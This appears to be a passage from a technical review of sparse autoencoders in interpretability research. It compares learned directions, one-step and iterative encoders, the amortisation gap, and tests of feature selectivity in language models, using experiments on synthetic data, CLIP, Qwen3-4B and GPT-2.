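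The linear probe's correlation fell to 0.07, close to the 0.12 expected from the earlier formula for average error. Under that formula, the best linear readouts explain an average share d/n of each feature's variance, where d is about 138 dimensions and n is 10,000 features. The readout for feature 1 still ranked inputs with a high value of that feature above the others about 93% of the time. A probe can therefore score well on one label even when linear readouts recover the features as a whole very poorly.

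### Wrong directions or a weak encoder

An autoencoder can fail because it has learned the wrong directions or because its one-step encoder uses the right directions badly. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute most of the error to the encoder and say that iterative inference substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with an autoencoder's own directions. But in an updated full text, they conclude that the learned directions are the main limit. They also attribute the failure to the directions on the project's code page, *Compositional Sparse OOD* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

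The updated conclusion is based on an experiment that kept each autoencoder's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whether FISTA started from zero or from the autoencoder's estimates. It should have risen considerably if the encoder were the main problem. DL-FISTA, which learned its own directions, reached 0.75 to 0.95. Varying FISTA's penalty over three orders of magnitude made little difference.

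A better search can't correct for wrong directions, as the pentagon example shows. Suppose an autoencoder has learned five directions that are all rotated by 36 degrees from the true ones. The vector a1 then lies midway between two learned directions and equals 0.618 times their sum. Even an exact solution to the sparse recovery problem with non-negative values will give two features with value 0.618 instead of one with value 1.

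With 5,000 features, the directions learned by the autoencoders and by DL-FISTA had an average cosine of only 0.2 to 0.35 with their best matches among the true directions. Random directions would do about as well at the width used, about 125 dimensions. When ten features were truly active in an input, the ReLU autoencoder activated about 120, of which only about one was correct. The TopK autoencoder activated ten, of which fewer than one was correct on average.

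The results for small layers also suggest that the encoder is the weak part. With 100 features, the TopK autoencoder learned good directions, with an average cosine of 0.93. Using those directions, FISTA reached a correlation of 0.87 on withheld combinations, while the TopK autoencoder's own outputs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment above, even on familiar combinations. Only about half of the features the autoencoder switched on were correct. An appendix reports that replacing the encoder consistently improved the autoencoders' results, especially on withheld combinations. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's statement that the replacement made no meaningful difference.

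The evidence is consistent with poor directions and the one-step encoder mattering at different stages. No encoder can recover the features while the directions are close to random, but once the directions are good, the one-step encoder becomes the main source of error. In the experiments with thousands of features, the directions stayed close to random, so those experiments can't show how much a better encoder would help at that scale.

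Learned directions that are poor on their own can still be a useful starting point. With 100 features, DL-FISTA started from the TopK autoencoder's directions and its score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of learning. Starting from random directions, it took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 features.

### Why one step cannot be exact

Even with the right directions, a one-step encoder cannot recover the features exactly. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for layers that have more features than dimensions and in which at least two features can be active at once with freely varying values. They assume that the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, so that sparse recovery succeeds. The difference between the encoder's result and the best sparse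 solution is called the *amortisation gap*, because training one fast encoder spreads the computation for inference over many inputs instead of solving each input separately.

Their geometric explanation is that the encoder computes its n readouts from a vector with only d dimensions, so the readouts can vary in only d independent ways. For a ReLU encoder, the earlier rank argument turns this into a short proof. Suppose the encoder's output is always correct. Whenever feature 1 is active, its unit must output a positive value, so the ReLU passes on every change in the readout. Changing the value of feature 2 while both are active must leave the output for feature 1 the same, so feature 2 must have zero overlap with the readout for feature 1. The same holds for every pair of features, so the table of responses would have only zeros off the diagonal, which is impossible when n exceeds d.

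The proof requires two features to be active at the same time. If only one is ever active, a readout with a ReLU can recover each feature exactly, as it does when two features are represented by opposite directions in one dimension.

The ambiguity also depends on features taking continuous values. If the features in the pentagon are only on or off, the readout takes only a few separate values, so an activation function that rises and falls can identify them. If the features vary continuously, a small change in another feature has the same effect on the readout as a small change in the target, so no function of that readout can distinguish the two changes.

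The theorem establishes that the gap exists but not its size. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states more cautiously that the gap can be nonzero. This wording fits a particular set of inputs better, because the proof covers all sparse combinations and a given network may produce only some of them.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. Like Barin-Pacela and colleagues, they scored methods by their average correlation with the true features. When they supplied the true directions, an encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-step encoder, and optimizing the feature values for each input scored higher still. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding, which finds each input's feature values iteratively, scored over 10% higher than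 the others. The gap widened in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

The experiment with true directions is the clearest evidence that the encoder matters, because bad directions can't explain the difference. The comparison with sparse coding is less clear, because the active values came from a normal distribution and about half were negative. Sparse coding could represent those negative values, but the autoencoder could not if its output passed through a ReLU.

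### Are standard autoencoders still linear decoders?

Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders remain in a "linear decoding regime". He bases this on Garg and colleagues' corollary that a non-decreasing activation function does not reduce the width that detection requires. He suggests this could explain why autoencoders fail on new combinations.

For encoders with a ReLU or JumpReLU, the claim is correct about detection, because each unit still applies a cut-off to one readout. It is wrong about estimating values, since in the one-dimensional example from Shi and colleagues, a ReLU decoder estimates rare features far more accurately than any linear decoder can.

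The corollary doesn't cover TopK encoders. In the pentagon, if exactly one feature is active, at any positive value, the largest readout belongs to that feature and equals its value. An encoder that keeps only the largest readout is therefore exact, which fixed cut-offs can't achieve when values vary.

With two active features, a TopK encoder can fail in the same way as a thresholded unit. When features 2 and 5 are both on, the absent feature 1 has the largest readout, so the encoder keeps it first. A TopK encoder compares units but doesn't subtract one feature's contribution from another's readout. It can therefore correct for differences in overall strength, but not for a mixture that raises an absent feature's readout above those of the active features.

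The limits of linear decoding don't fully explain the autoencoders' failures in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the best linear readouts would explain about 47% of each feature's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. The autoencoders reached only 0.35 to 0.45, so they must also have had another problem, such as poor directions.

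### Iterative encoders on trained networks

Vompa's own autoencoder, IHT-SAE, starts with a TopK encoder's estimates and uses the learned directions to refine them through several rounds of iterative hard thresholding. Training also sets the size of each correction.

He compared it with a one-step TopK autoencoder and one based on matching pursuit, using activation vectors from two trained networks. One was CLIP, a vision model, on pictures of pets. The other was the language model Qwen3-4B, on simple children's stories. All the autoencoders could use 32 features per input and had four times as many features as the network's layer had dimensions. Besides the variance explained, he measured how much the network's loss rose when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activation vector. The table gives averages over three training runs:

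| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TopK | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.89% | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

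Eight rounds of refinement cut the added loss by about 60% on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds made almost no difference, and more rounds increased the loss. Matching pursuit did best on both networks, cutting the added loss by 58% on Qwen3-4B.

Vompa attributes the difference to the distribution of feature values. In the language model, a few active values were much larger than the rest, which favours matching pursuit. This explanation fits the almost constant variance explained, since a few very large values can account for nearly all the variance whether or not an encoder finds the weaker features. But two networks are too few to test it properly.

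The improvements also can't be attributed to the encoder alone, because each autoencoder learned its own directions and an iterative encoder may have helped by improving them. The iterative encoder also used more computation. Each round takes about as much computation as one pass through the one-step encoder, and 16 rounds take about as much as 32 steps of matching pursuit.

Neither measure in the table shows that an autoencoder has separated the features. The pentagon directions turned by 36 degrees represent one feature as a mixture of two others, yet they reconstruct a1 perfectly, so replacing a1 with the reconstruction would add no loss.

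O'Neill and colleagues judged learned features by how easily a person or model could describe them. They trained three kinds of encoder on activation vectors from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of text. Each method learned 16,896 directions in the layer's 768-dimensional space. For 500 features per method, one copy of GPT-4o wrote a description from the texts that activated the feature most strongly. A second copy used the description to predict which of several new texts would activate the feature. The predictions were scored with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of predicted activations that were right with the share of real activations that the second copy predicted.

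The one-step autoencoder and a locally competitive network both had median scores of about 0.6, while an encoder with one hidden layer reached 0.83. More computation in the encoder helped the hidden-layer encoder but not the competitive network, even though only the latter explicitly searches for a sparse solution. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the competitive network poorly, and they say the hidden-layer encoder's advantage still needs an explanation.

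These scores are weak evidence about mixtures because the descriptions came from the strongest activations, where the target is most likely to dominate. A unit that responds most strongly to one subject and less strongly to various mixtures could still get a good description. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the strongest activations can miss such cases.

Classification tests compare the methods on a practical task, but they don't measure whether a method recovers the underlying features either. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes using autoencoder features sometimes beat other probes on individual datasets, but adding the autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement. This doesn't show that linear readouts separate features from mixtures. A probe can succeed by using combinations of features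 that usually accompany its label, and features from an autoencoder that has learned poor directions wouldn't improve it.

### Pure directions and mixtures in language models

An autoencoder's errors don't show what the network's own later layers can do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out iterative sparse recovery similar to LISTA if they have suitable weights. He says it is unknown how far language models use this ability.

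Researchers can test whether later layers read features through thresholds by changing an activation vector, letting the rest of the network run, and measuring how much the output changes. If the layers do use thresholds, the effect should depend on the direction of the change as well as its length. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a change of length 1 along a feature direction raises that feature's readout by 1, while a change of the same length in a random direction typically alters each readout by 0.036. A change of length 1 along an equal mixture of 20 nearly perpendicular features raises each of their readouts by about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would block the mixture but let the single-feature change through.

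In a smooth version of this idea, the response to a change is the sum of all its readouts, each raised to a power p. If two features are perpendicular and all changes have the same length, an equal mixture of the two produces 2^(1 − p/2) times the response to either feature alone. The responses are equal when p = 2, and the mixture's response is half as large when p = 4. So an exponent above 2 is a sign of selectivity when features barely overlap.

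In a crowded layer, it may not be enough. For any change of length 1 in the pentagon's plane, the squares of the five readouts add up to 2.5, and their fourth powers add up to 1.875. A network whose response was either of these sums would respond equally to a change along one of the five feature directions and to a change along any direction between them.

There is little direct evidence from language models. The GPT-2 experiments cited in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* found that small changes hardly affected the output. One would expect this from thresholds that remove interference, but a network without them could produce a similar result. If the effect is measured by how far the output moves from its original value, counting movement either way as positive, the measure is at its minimum when there is no change. Any smooth measure is flat at its minimum, so very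 small changes in any direction have little effect on it. The flat region is evidence of error correction only if it is wider than the smoothness of the measure would produce.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* comes closer to testing the difference between pure directions and mixtures, because it fits the exponent. It found exponents above 2 for contrastive directions, which rules out a purely quadratic response there. This doesn't establish that the network can distinguish each of its features from mixtures of the others, because the result covers one class of directions and the pentagon example shows that an exponent above 2 can leave crowded features unseparated.

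A stronger response along particular directions can also have other causes. Activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and later layers may be more sensitive to the directions with more variation. A fair comparison would therefore use random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activation vectors, and mixtures of the same length as the pure changes. Researchers also need to know which directions are pure. If they take these from an autoencoder that has learned mixtures, a strong response to a supposed mixture might be a response to a real feature.
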